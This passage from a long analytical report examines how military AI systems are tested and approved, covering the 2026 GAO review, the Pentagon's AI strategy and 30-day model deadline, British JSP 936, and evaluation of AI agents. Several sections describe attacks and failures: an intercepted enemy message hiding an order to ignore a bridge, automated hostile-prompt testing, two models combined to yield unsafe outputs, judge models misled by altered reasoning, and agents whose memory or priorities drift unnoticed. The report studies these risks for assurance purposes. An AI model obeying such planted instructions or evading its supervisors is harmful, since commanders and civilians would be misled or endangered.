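|---|---|---|---|
| Storing every version of the code, data and model | Transfers unchanged | Transfers unchanged | Needs none of the six conditions |
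| Automatic builds, security scans and regression tests | Transfers unchanged | Transfers unchanged | A failure can block a release, but a pass doesn't justify one |
| Frequent retraining | Transfers with conditions | Transfers unchanged | The team needs fresh test data and people who play the enemy |
| Remote updates | Transfers with conditions | Transfers unchanged | Units need to know which version each aircraft is running and how long installation takes |
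| Shadow running | Transfers with conditions | Transfers unchanged | Experts check the disagreements, and other tests cover analysts' reactions and any model that steers |
| Canary release | Transfers with conditions | Transfers unchanged | For targeting, the version has already passed every safety test, and the team is looking for technical faults |
| Rollback | Transfers with conditions | Transfers with conditions | The old version still works, crews have practised restoring it, and someone can cancel orders already placed |
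| A/B test with recorded data | Transfers with conditions | Transfers unchanged | Analysts use footage whose contents the team knows, and no output reaches a live operation |
| A/B test in live operations | Does not transfer | Transfers with conditions | In maintenance, both groups keep their normal inspections |
| Automatic release when the average score improves | Does not transfer | Transfers with conditions | An average can hide harm to one group, so routine uses need limits on costly errors |
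| Releasing early and repairing the faults that users report | Does not transfer | Transfers with conditions | The first report may follow a death, so this suits only errors that people can notice and reverse |

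## Who does the checks, who may waive them, and what audits have found

Many of the conditions for using commercial methods in targeting depend on somebody who checks a new version of the detector and can refuse it. That person needs independence, so that their pay, career and deadlines don't depend on the release going ahead. They also need the expertise to tell good evidence from bad, and the authority to stop the release or take the matter straight to someone who will. An organisation can provide any one of these without the others, so a rule that requires only "independent review" may achieve very little.

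### When a delivery team tests itself

Suppose the detector's developers decide for themselves whether each version is ready, and their manager has promised May's version to a unit by the first of the month. The contract requires 90% recall, but the new version finds only 87 of 100 vehicles. The team checks the 13 misses and correctly concludes that four were mislabelled civilian lorries. It removes those four, and recall rises to 87 out of 96, or 91%. Nobody has lied, but the team wouldn't have looked for labelling mistakes if the first score had been 93%, and it didn't search for vehicles that the labellers had overlooked. If it had found four of those, and the detector had missed them too, recall would have fallen back to 87%.

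The team knows the model better than anyone, but it may also lack other expertise. Its engineers may not know what ambulances look like in the region or how to run a trial with analysts. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports workshops on certifying machinery, concludes that developing or auditing an assurance case for an AI safety function requires a high level of expertise in both safety assurance and data science. Ideally, two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but the workshops identified finding objective criteria as a problem.

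A lack of authority is easy to overlook. A tester on the team might notice that May's version marks too many buses and report it to the manager who promised the delivery date. The release gate offers no protection if the developers can edit its settings, because they can raise the limit for buses from 3% to 6% and the pipeline will pass the same model.

Using outside assessors makes checks more independent but doesn't necessarily solve other problems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype method for such assessors, which was applied to two real systems and discussed with experts. The paper reports initial evidence that the method was usable, but also that weak incentives and limited resources hold such work back. To reduce the cost, it suggests starting while a team is still deciding what its system is for. That is sensible, although an assessor who has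 spent a year helping to shape a design may find it harder to reject. Suppliers can also withhold part of an assurance case to protect their intellectual property, leaving the assessor to judge a model without seeing how it was trained.

An independent assessor also needs a standard that the team didn't write. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reviewed 37 British and European Union documents on AI assurance in civilian public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The Pentagon's 2025 assurance framework leaves the same choices open. If the detector's developers choose 90% recall as the standard, an assessor can confirm that they met it but has no grounds for saying it was too low.

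Developers should still test their own work, because they know where the model is weak and can find faults months before an outsider would. But they shouldn't be the only people who test it or the ones who decide.

### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO published its review of Responsible AI at the Pentagon on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten components (organisations such as the military services and defence agencies) about one AI use each. The ten projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The table combines the survey results with GAO's findings about the staff and plans behind the policy.

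| What GAO counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Officials who said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 of 10 |
| Components that said sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets | 6 of 10 |
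| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Incomplete lines of effort from the 2022 pathway, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

The other six projects did not necessarily have aligned requirements, because some officials may have answered "don't know", as three did about monitoring. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. Not knowing about monitoring is less worrying for a prototype than for a system in service, though the team should decide on monitoring before it builds the software that would keep the logs.

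The six teams that identified risks may have been more careful, since assessments are meant to identify risks. It would be more useful to know whether the other four teams looked for any.

The ten cases can't represent the 378 uses that the Pentagon reported, because they make up less than 3% of the total and GAO didn't choose them at random. Even in a random sample of ten, three officials giving this answer would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. The survey shows that these gaps exist in some projects, including military ones, but not how common they are.

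The staffing figures don't have this problem, because they cover the whole division. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. If each of the 378 uses took one of those three people a working week to review, reviewing them all once would take almost two and a half years. The central office issues guidance and the components carry it out, so these reviews aren't the central staff's job. But the components wanted help, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

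The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where components can compare problems. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during that time. When the council resumed, it still had no charter to define its duties or how often it should meet.

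GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it hadn't carried out either by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring the department to act on two older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, these were to define each organisation's duties in collaborating on AI, and to assign an owner and a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. GAO's record of the workforce recommendations shows that the Pentagon had planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. The department therefore lacked a full count of its AI experts, in addition to having too few.

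Filling the seven posts wouldn't give the division authority over projects. Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal department instruction. The division's independence is also limited. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while reducing policy barriers. If a test shows that a popular system isn't ready, the same small office has reasons both to delay it and to speed its adoption.

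### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It directs the department to become an "AI-first" force, starting with seven "pace-setting projects". One gives chatbots to three million staff, and another develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

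Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, evaluation and certification, alongside contracting, hiring and permission to run software on defence networks. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning any that Congress hasn't written into law. This power covers testing rules, although the strategy doesn't order anyone to skip a test. It sets no criteria for using the power, no expiry date for waivers and no duty to record who accepts the added risk.

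That power could apply to most of the American rules described so far, because the ethical principles, the tenets, the manual on testing AI and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy. A lawyer might argue that some of them carry out legal duties that the board can't waive, such as obligations under the law of war. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, adds a newer limit. It requires national security agencies to test AI systems for qualities including security and reliability, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The board answers to the Secretary, so it presumably can't cancel an instruction from the President, though it might still decide that a very short test is enough.

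The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the board. Since August 2025, the Under Secretary has also overseen the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which includes the Responsible AI Division and previously reported to the Deputy Secretary. One official is therefore in charge of both the people who promote the safeguards and the board that can waive them. This could work well if the Under Secretary listened to the division before granting a waiver, but the strategy doesn't require that.

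Hegseth also redefines Responsible AI, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, or models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Officials had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a main criterion for purchases. The passage neither mentions nor repeals the ethical principles of 2020, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as a way of implementing them. But Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so a programme manager could reasonably wonder which definition takes priority.

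The new definition is barely relevant to a system like the vehicle detector, which doesn't answer questions and has no ideology. A detector could meet the definition and still mark one bus in 20 as a military vehicle.

The strategy's measures of success may influence the detector's team more than its definitions do. Officials must measure how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy new versions and rank a wider group of AI efforts by speed and impact. They will base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. "Mission impact" could include harm and missed targets if somebody chose to count them, but the strategy sets no separate measure of errors. If a manager held back May's version to fix its errors on buses, the delay would therefore appear in the next month's figures, but the errors might not appear in any.

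### The operational test office and Congress

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest of any Pentagon body to combining independence, expertise and authority. Congress created it in 1983, outside the services that buy weapons, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes but can't veto a weapon. The office also issued the 2024 manual on operational testing of AI.

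In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. In his memorandum, he cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law. The office kept its legal independence, so the main loss is expertise. It has fewer people to design tests, visit trials and question a contractor's statistics, and the cut came just after it had taken on procedures for AI, which is unusually hard to test. A smaller office could still be effective if it dropped only duplicated work, but outsiders can't easily tell which tests no longer happen.

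Congress has considered adding a different kind of check. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Pentagon research institute INSS, reports that the House and Senate Armed Services Committees both included provisions for AI governance frameworks and for cross-functional teams to manage, oversee and assess models in their versions of the fiscal year 2026 defence bill. It matters whether the final Act includes such a duty, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive a requirement set by law. But the teams would also need staff, and Hegseth reduced the operational test office even though it had a firm basis in law.

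### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

Britain gives oversight to senior people inside each defence organisation. In May 2024, the Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2024) told its AI Ethics Advisory Panel that every organisation was nominating a senior officer to build the right culture, partly to assure ministers and ultimately Parliament that responsible practice was in place. These officers are now called Responsible AI Senior Officers, and seventeen organisations have one, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the agency that buys equipment.

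Each officer makes sure that the organisation has suitable processes, training and routes for reporting serious risks upwards. Once a year, the officer submits a statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. The MOD calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the MOD's first public summary of the annual statements, explains that the officers don't develop, test or certify AI systems and aren't responsible for assuring individual ones.

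An Army officer's statement could therefore be accurate without showing that the detector works. It might confirm that the Army has a procedure for assessing ethical risk and has trained its project teams to use it. In the year the statement covers, the detector would have gone through 12 versions. Whoever the risk rating requires would decide whether to accept the ethical risk of any version, so the senior officer's role is to make sure that the decision goes to that person.

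This arrangement puts a senior officer in charge and leaves the technical work to specialists, which is reasonable when that officer is responsible for hundreds or thousands of staff. It provides less independence, because the officer works for the organisation that wants to use the AI. The Ministry's ethics panel includes outside critics and had met ten times by October 2025. It reviews draft policy and some real cases, but it only advises.

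The Ministry says its progress is at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority said they weren't yet using AI. The Ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but the report doesn't give the number of systems assessed, delayed or refused, so readers can't check this conclusion. The report also urges the Ministry to act on "the report's recommendations" without listing any.

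The admissions are more informative because an organisation has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. Every statement listed the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge. The Ministry also reports that the work of turning policy into guidance for specific uses is unfinished, and that organisations need more consistent contract terms. Some organisations may not know enough about AI to judge what suppliers offer them.

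Contracts matter because much of the evidence about a model belongs to the company that built it. Under JSP 936, teams must monitor performance at an appropriate rate and continue assurance whenever a model changes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts don't yet set out these duties in concrete terms. If the contract for the detector doesn't give the Army the right to access the test footage or an earlier version, a senior officer can't create that right by asking for it in an annual statement.

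The American report came from GAO, which works for Congress and questioned the Pentagon from outside, whereas in the British report the Ministry summarised what its own organisations had said about themselves. GAO's ten cases are a small sample, but they include answers that the Pentagon might have preferred not to publish.

### Where JSP 936 is hard to apply

For *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), a structured interpretive review, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow worked through the British directive's requirements and considered what each would demand in practice. They grouped the difficulties into eight themes. These include whether evidence and argument are adequate, how to manage the evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics, according to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a summary on PulseAugur, a site that tracks AI research. The study concludes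 that the directive is a good foundation for governance but that applying it well requires further methods, guidance and organisational skills.

For the detector, one question under the first theme is whether finding 90 of 100 vehicles is enough evidence. Two competent teams could answer it differently and both believe they had followed the directive.

The study interprets requirements, so it can show where a team will have to make its own decisions, but not how often real teams have trouble with those decisions or release something unsafe as a result. Its conclusion is credible partly because the Ministry's own report describes the same shortage of guidance and skills.

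The Defence AI Centre has since begun to fill the gap with its 2026 *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which follows the stages of a system's life, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a letter about a new AI taskforce, MOD also promises a new strategic approach to AI, with detailed plans from each part of defence. One of the taskforce's aims is to use swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, which would require much harder assurance decisions than the vehicle detector does.

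### The argument for speed

Hegseth's reason for removing barriers is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, but the word usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. The argument has three premises, each partly right: delay reduces military advantage, existing reviews duplicate one another, and an armed force learns more from using a system than from testing it.

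**Delay reduces a force's advantage.** The war in Ukraine supports this premise, since both sides change their drones and defences within weeks. A force that takes a year to approve each update will often field models trained on equipment the enemy no longer uses. Waiting can also get people killed, as it did at Dhahran.

But the risks depend on the system, and Hegseth applies one comparison to all of them. A faulty chatbot that drafts leave requests wastes some time, so the department can release it quickly and repair it later. If the department moves fast with software that recommends targets, a fault may cause the same mistake in a hundred places before anyone notices. Delay also does no military harm if the new version is worse than the old one, and the team usually needs a test to find that out. The premise is therefore a good argument for testing quickly and deciding urgent cases first,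 but it doesn't establish that delay is the larger risk for every system.

**Reviews duplicate one another.** Kapusta and colleagues, who include Pentagon staff, also complain that separate offices ask for similar tests and reports. Hegseth wants more reciprocity, in which an office lets software run on its network because another office has already approved it. If the Navy has already scanned the detector's code for security flaws, the Army gains little by scanning it again.

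Two reviews that look alike may still find different faults. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of serious faults. If they search independently, together they catch 91%, so cancelling the second review lets through 21 more faults in every 100. If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's tests, cancelling the second review loses nothing. The Barrier Removal Board would need to know which case applies. It could ask which claim about the system would lack evidence without the review, and refuse the waiver if nobody could answer.

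Running reviews in parallel can also save time without losing a check. Three four-week reviews take 12 weeks one after another but only four in parallel. This needs enough reviewers, so vacant posts and a smaller test office make it harder.

**People learn more from using a system than from testing it.** Hegseth wants to give operators AI and gather feedback "within days not years". Testers can't foresee every condition, and soldiers find faults that nobody imagined in the laboratory. For example, Israeli recordings from Patriot batteries in service revealed the clock error. A unit may also learn that a technically excellent tool is useless because its display can't be read in sunlight.

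Learning from use requires somebody to find out what really happened, record it and tell other units. The detector's team might check five of the 200 boxes the detector draws in a day, and there would be no record of the vehicles it missed. GAO found that three of ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously, and that the council in which components could compare problems had stopped meeting for months. An earlier GAO report found that the Pentagon and three other agencies weren't prepared to collect lessons from buying AI, including lessons about testing requirements, because their policies didn't require it. The Pentagon would need to get better at recording what happens in use before it could rely on that instead of tests.

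An analyst can correct a chatbot's bad summary, but if a targeting aid misidentifies a bus, the passengers may be killed. Exercises and shadow running can provide much of the experience gained from live use without that risk.

Hegseth went further in a speech about the strategy, saying that barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting would count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This idea is useful if officials also count a lack of testing as an operational risk. Soldiers are put at risk when a test takes eight months because no range is available, and also when a system has not been tested at all.

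### Whether assurance speeds adoption

One reply to Hegseth is that assurance speeds up adoption. The Pentagon itself argued in 2022 that Responsible AI would overcome hesitancy by building trust. Kapusta and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of many AI systems partly to uncertainty about testing, assurance, requirements and purchasing. The British Ministry of Defence says that JSP 936 has helped teams proceed with more confidence and helped companies understand what it wants. It also notes that poor assurance can result in using a system before it is safe or adopting it too late.

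An official who doesn't know what evidence is enough will probably ask for more or put off the decision. Agreeing on what is enough at the start of a project could avoid that delay.

The evidence that early assurance makes projects faster is thin, though. It comes mainly from offices whose job is to promote responsible AI, and none of them compares similar projects with and without early assurance. A shortage of qualified assessors could also cancel the benefit, for example if a project had to wait six months for one. CETaS's *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* examines problems in both the supply of assurance and the demand for it.

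The claim is more convincing for systems that change often. Suppose a team spends 26 weeks building automatic tests, agreeing limits and writing an assurance case that it can update, and each later release takes one week to approve instead of five. The team recovers the 26 weeks by the seventh release. For software that the developers will release once and never change, the same work would be mostly delay, and a single careful test would be enough. The pace-setting projects are supposed to update their systems constantly, so they have more to gain from this investment than most of the Pentagon's older programmes, if somebody funds the first 26 weeks.

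## General-purpose models and agents supplied by outside firms

The vehicle detector's team chooses its data, labels and release dates, but a unit that uses a large language model usually chooses none of these because an outside firm trains the model and decides when to replace it. Language models are general-purpose, meaning they can do many tasks and weren't built for one military use. In August 2026 the Pentagon added two of them, Grok and ChatGPT, to a department-wide portal that already offered Gemini, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

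Suppose the detector's analysts also start using such a model. It reads patrol reports, intercepted messages and the detector's log, then drafts a daily summary of enemy vehicle movements. An analyst checks the draft and sends it to the commander.

### What the unit can't see or control

The supplier rarely discloses all its training data, so the unit can't trace a requirement to the data as the British Ministry of Defence asks. The unit also can't tell whether the training data included the test questions. If 30 of 100 test questions were online and the model memorised the answers, it could score 86% while answering only 80% of new questions correctly.

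The supplier decides when to release new versions. The detector's developers know which footage they added in May, but the unit may get only a short note about what the supplier changed in a general-purpose model. The military's model may also differ from the public one. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, mentions early deployments of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) tuned for the military. Published test scores for the public versions may not apply to them.

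Someone can also give the model a new task without changing any software. An analyst who asks it to rank the vehicles as targets is using it for something much riskier, and evidence about its summaries is of little help in judging its rankings.

Even for the same job, a model's behaviour depends on the prompt (the written instructions), the tools it can use and the documents it retrieves. Changing "list confirmed vehicles" to "list likely vehicles" could have much the same effect as lowering the detector's confidence threshold. Retrieved documents are particularly dangerous because the model may treat their contents as instructions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that checks on an input's format don't prevent this. An enemy who expects the unit to intercept a message could include an order to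 ignore movements near a certain bridge, and the message would still pass those checks.

Many of the pipeline's checks still work, because they need only the model's outputs or things the unit owns.

| Task | With the detector | With a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Compare digital fingerprints | Compare fingerprints if the supplier hands over the model's files, or else rely on its version label |
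| Control the settings | Store the threshold and software | Store the prompts, tool permissions and document collection too |
| Run regression tests | Run each test once | Run each test several times, because answers can vary |
| Trace an error to training data | Search the footage | Ask the supplier |
| Correct a fault | Retrain | Change the prompt, filter the output, restrict the use or wait for the supplier |
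| Restore an old version | Load the stored copy | Load it only if the contract still allows its use |

### The 30-day deadline

The unit may have little time for these checks. In the January 2026 strategy, under the heading "AI Model Parity", the Department of War says it can't work with models that are "months or years old". Hegseth orders the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The 30-day target is to be a primary criterion for future model purchases. Programme managers must also require modular designs with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

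The wording leaves some room for testing. It requires the department to be able to deploy a model within 30 days of its public release, but doesn't require every unit to switch to it. A supplier could also give testers the model before release. But the paragraph sets no test that a model must pass, no exception for targeting, and no procedure for a test that is unfinished on day 30. Since the strategy also measures deployment speed, many offices will probably treat 30 days as a target for actual use.

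### What a mission-specific evaluation would need

For the summary tool, the unit might require that fewer than 1 in 50 summaries contain a serious false statement, such as placing a tank column in the wrong village. By the rule of three, the unit would need to check about 150 summaries and find no such error. If two experts each spend half an hour comparing every summary with its sources, the check takes 150 hours of work in total.

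The unit also needs to know whether the tool helps analysts. It needs about 200 answers with the tool and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of questions analysts answer correctly. Twenty analysts could each answer ten questions with the tool and ten without it. At half an hour a question, the trial would take another 200 working hours.

| Days | Work | What must exist before day 1 |
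|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Install the model on a copy of the classified network and record its settings | The copy, a contract and security approval |
| 4–6 | Put 500 stored questions to the old and new models, ten times each | Questions and agreed answers that the supplier hasn't seen |
| 5–14 | Check 150 summaries of recent reports | Experts with security clearances and a definition of a serious error |
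| 8–18 | Run the trial with analysts | Twenty available analysts and questions with known answers |
| 12–22 | Plant false reports and hidden instructions, and slow or cut the network | People to play the enemy and a way to simulate a poor connection |
| 23–27 | Correct the prompts and repeat the tests | Spare test material |
| 28–30 | Decide, brief the analysts and install | An official who has already agreed the limits |

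This schedule barely fits, and only if everything in the last column is ready. Writing the 500 questions and agreeing on the answers would take 167 hours at 20 minutes per question. Changing the prompt on day 23 also creates a new configuration, so some results from the first three weeks will no longer apply.

If the department uses one model for 12 purposes and evaluating it for each one takes 350 staff hours, the full evaluation takes 4,200 hours, or a month of full-time work for 28 people. If three suppliers each release a new model every quarter, the department would have to do this 12 times a year.

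Thirty days is therefore realistic for a summary tool whose tests already exist and whose output an analyst checks, but much less realistic for a model that recommends targets. Showing that such a model's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 error-free trials, which would occupy 20 people for the whole month if each trial took one hour of expert time.

### A critique of the deadline and a reply

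In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept that the Pentagon needed to remove barriers to AI, but criticise it for not building the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. They report that during the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

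Kane and Chaudhry argue that general-purpose models need more testing than older systems because their reliability varies so much between tasks. On a benchmark called HalluLens, leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions, and they invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. Because the models write fluently, operators may defer to them too readily. But Kane and Chaudhry also predict that operators will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has established where it fails, which would defeat the purpose of deploying it quickly.

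They make a similar criticism of NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026. The memorandum treats assurance as one of its four pillars and requires new models to be deployed within a month, but it does not identify an office responsible for assurance or direct money to the work.

Some of Kane and Chaudhry's evidence is weaker than their overall argument. HalluLens dates from 2025, so its figures describe older models, and they measure answers to short questions, which is a different task from summarising documents supplied to the model. Kane and Chaudhry also say that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects and has made no statement about their status. However, the Pentagon announced the launch of one of them, Agent Network, in June, though a launch is not the demonstration that was due in July.

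A defender of the deadline could reply that delaying a new model leaves people using an old one, which also makes mistakes. The Department of War says frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If the old model makes serious errors in 4% of summaries and the new one in 2%, a three-month delay at 100 summaries a day produces about 180 more summaries with serious errors. An enemy may be able to use the new model the day it is released. According to INSS, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department has historically used too little AI. A fixed deadline could also force the department to build a permanent evaluation team, which it might otherwise keep postponing.

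This reply, like Hegseth's general case for speed, works best where people can catch mistakes, and a unit still needs to test whether the new model is better at its task. The two positions are compatible if the department funds the evaluation teams and lets them refuse a model on day 30. Kane and Chaudhry's most convincing point is that nobody has clearly been given the job of evaluating models and refusing those that fall short.

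### The call for an evaluation harness

The Pentagon has tried to buy some of the missing capacity. In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, software that gives tasks to AI models and scores the results. The project is called Mystic Depot, according to ExecutiveGov. The unit also asked for methods of writing benchmarks (sets of tasks with scoring rules) for unclassified, secret and top-secret work.

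The harness has to accept any supplier's model without favouring one design. The defence journalist Michael Peck reports that it must also simulate operational stress and failing networks, and automatically attack models with hostile prompts. For the summary tool, a test might remove half the patrol reports and check whether the summary states that there is too little information or includes invented vehicles.

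The harness must also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to know whether the team does better than both people and AI working alone. If analysts answer 80% of questions correctly, the model 91% and analysts with the model 88%, the tool has helped the analysts, but the team still does worse than the model alone. Analysts might be overruling correct answers. This alone wouldn't justify removing them, because the model's 9% of errors could be more dangerous than the analysts' errors.

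The benchmarks have to resist gaming, use publicly downloadable models as a baseline, and distinguish levels of performance. A benchmark on which every model scores 99% wouldn't help an official choose between them.

Companies had until 24 March to respond. By early December no contract or test results appeared to be public, though the Defense Innovation Unit could have made an award without announcing it. The call shows that the Pentagon has identified what it needs, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon has obtained it.

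### How agents break the assumptions behind testing

Agents will be hard to assess even with a good harness. An agent is a model connected to memory and tools so it can pursue a goal through many steps without asking a person at each one. The Pentagon says Agent Network will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. This is part of command and control, the exercise of a commander's authority over forces.

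Richard and colleagues examined how well existing test methods suit AI agents. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions that hold less well for agents and grouped them under specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability. This mainly affects the argument of the assurance case, because a test result can be accurate and satisfy every procedure yet no longer support a conclusion about how the agent will behave in service.

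Specifiability means testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose suitable tests. They normally divide its behaviour into groups and test an example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving a maintenance team between support areas, or moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. These look like the same kind of action, so a tester who tries only the first would miss a potentially disastrous mistake.

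Testers also assume that they know the inputs, but an agent may choose which radar or database to consult. If testers change the weather in a simulation, the agent may also consult different sources, and they won't know which change caused the new result. A third assumption is that the system's connections stay fixed. When an ally's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement, and the testers' list of approved connections is out of date.

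Stability covers three more assumptions, starting with repeatability. Each of an agent's steps affects the next, so two headquarters could give it the same problem and receive different plans. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Real errors are often related, so testers have to repeat whole tasks instead of multiplying the scores for single steps.

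Testers also assume that the system's objective won't change. An agent may reorder a commander's priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misunderstood what the commander wants, and the new list could look the same in both cases. The remaining assumption about stability is that old evidence stays current.

Composability means that tests of the parts help predict the behaviour of the whole. An agent that plans a campaign might delegate the planning of supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each could return a sensible plan, but the plans might assume different positions and timings for the same forces. Testing the three agents separately wouldn't reveal the contradiction.

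Supervisability means that a person can understand what the system is doing and has the authority and time to stop it. An agent that proposes reallocating units produces more proposals as the fighting intensifies, leaving the supervising officer less time to review each one. If the officer approves 99% of them, the agent may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. A headquarters could also insert a few deliberately bad proposals during exercises and count how many the officer catches.

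### Evidence currency

Richard and colleagues use the term "evidence currency" for the assumption that a test result remains informative until someone declares a change to the system. A unit that retrains its detector or edits a prompt can record the change and revalidate the system, but an agent with lasting memory can change without any retraining or prompt edit.

In one example, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships for a naval force. When one officer takes over from another, the agent passes on its earlier inferences and observations without distinguishing between them. A guess that a radar contact was a fishing boat may influence its conclusions for weeks. None of this material was in its memory during testing, yet the software version is the same and nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the test evidence current but would remove the feature that makes the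 agent useful to the incoming officer.

One proposed remedy is to give evidence an expiry date. Another is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, run it and the fielded agent on the same sample of live inputs, and compare what they do. The team first has to measure how much the results vary by chance. If the frozen copy succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the fielded agent in 14 of 20, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 12% of the time even if the two were equally good. If they succeed in 90 and 70 of 100 runs each, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The team would still have to decide whether the difference justified withdrawing the agent, and Richard and colleagues say nobody has established suitable thresholds.

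### Proposed remedies and their evidence

Richard and colleagues think current methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is safe for command and control", but that narrower claims are possible. They propose ten, which the table condenses into three groups.

| Subject of the claims | Proposed methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do (3 claims) | Approve one role in stated conditions, judge each step as well as the final answer, and block forbidden actions automatically | Nobody can turn every general order into exact rules |
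| Whether it has changed (3 claims) | Measure normal variation, record and replay its steps, and trace and correct false memories | A false memory may spread to other agents before the correction does |
| How agents work together (4 claims) | Test and attack the complete system, insert known faults where agents exchange work, and reopen approval when an agent joins | The number of combinations grows very quickly |

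Automatic blocking is the most immediately useful of these for a high-risk action. Software outside the agent could block any order it gives to move a unit unless a named officer had approved it, regardless of how the agent reached its decision. The agent could still make a bad recommendation, but it couldn't carry one out alone.

Testers may use a second language model to judge thousands of intermediate steps. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They therefore consider these judges better for flagging cases for human review than for certifying a system.

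Their central conclusions rest on analysis of the properties of agents, from which they inferred that existing methods would come under strain. They didn't test any agents, and their command-and-control scenarios are invented. They chose the dozen experts they interviewed through personal contacts, and they used only public documents, so they may have missed solutions to some of these problems in classified programmes.

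In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked separately. This is good evidence that components can be unsafe in combination even if each is safe separately, but the attacker assembled that combination and no military headquarters was using it. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The largest gap is in supervisability, the safeguard that governments most often promise. Richard and colleagues didn't assess remedies for it because these depend on studies of human operators that they hadn't reviewed.

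### The Anthropic dispute

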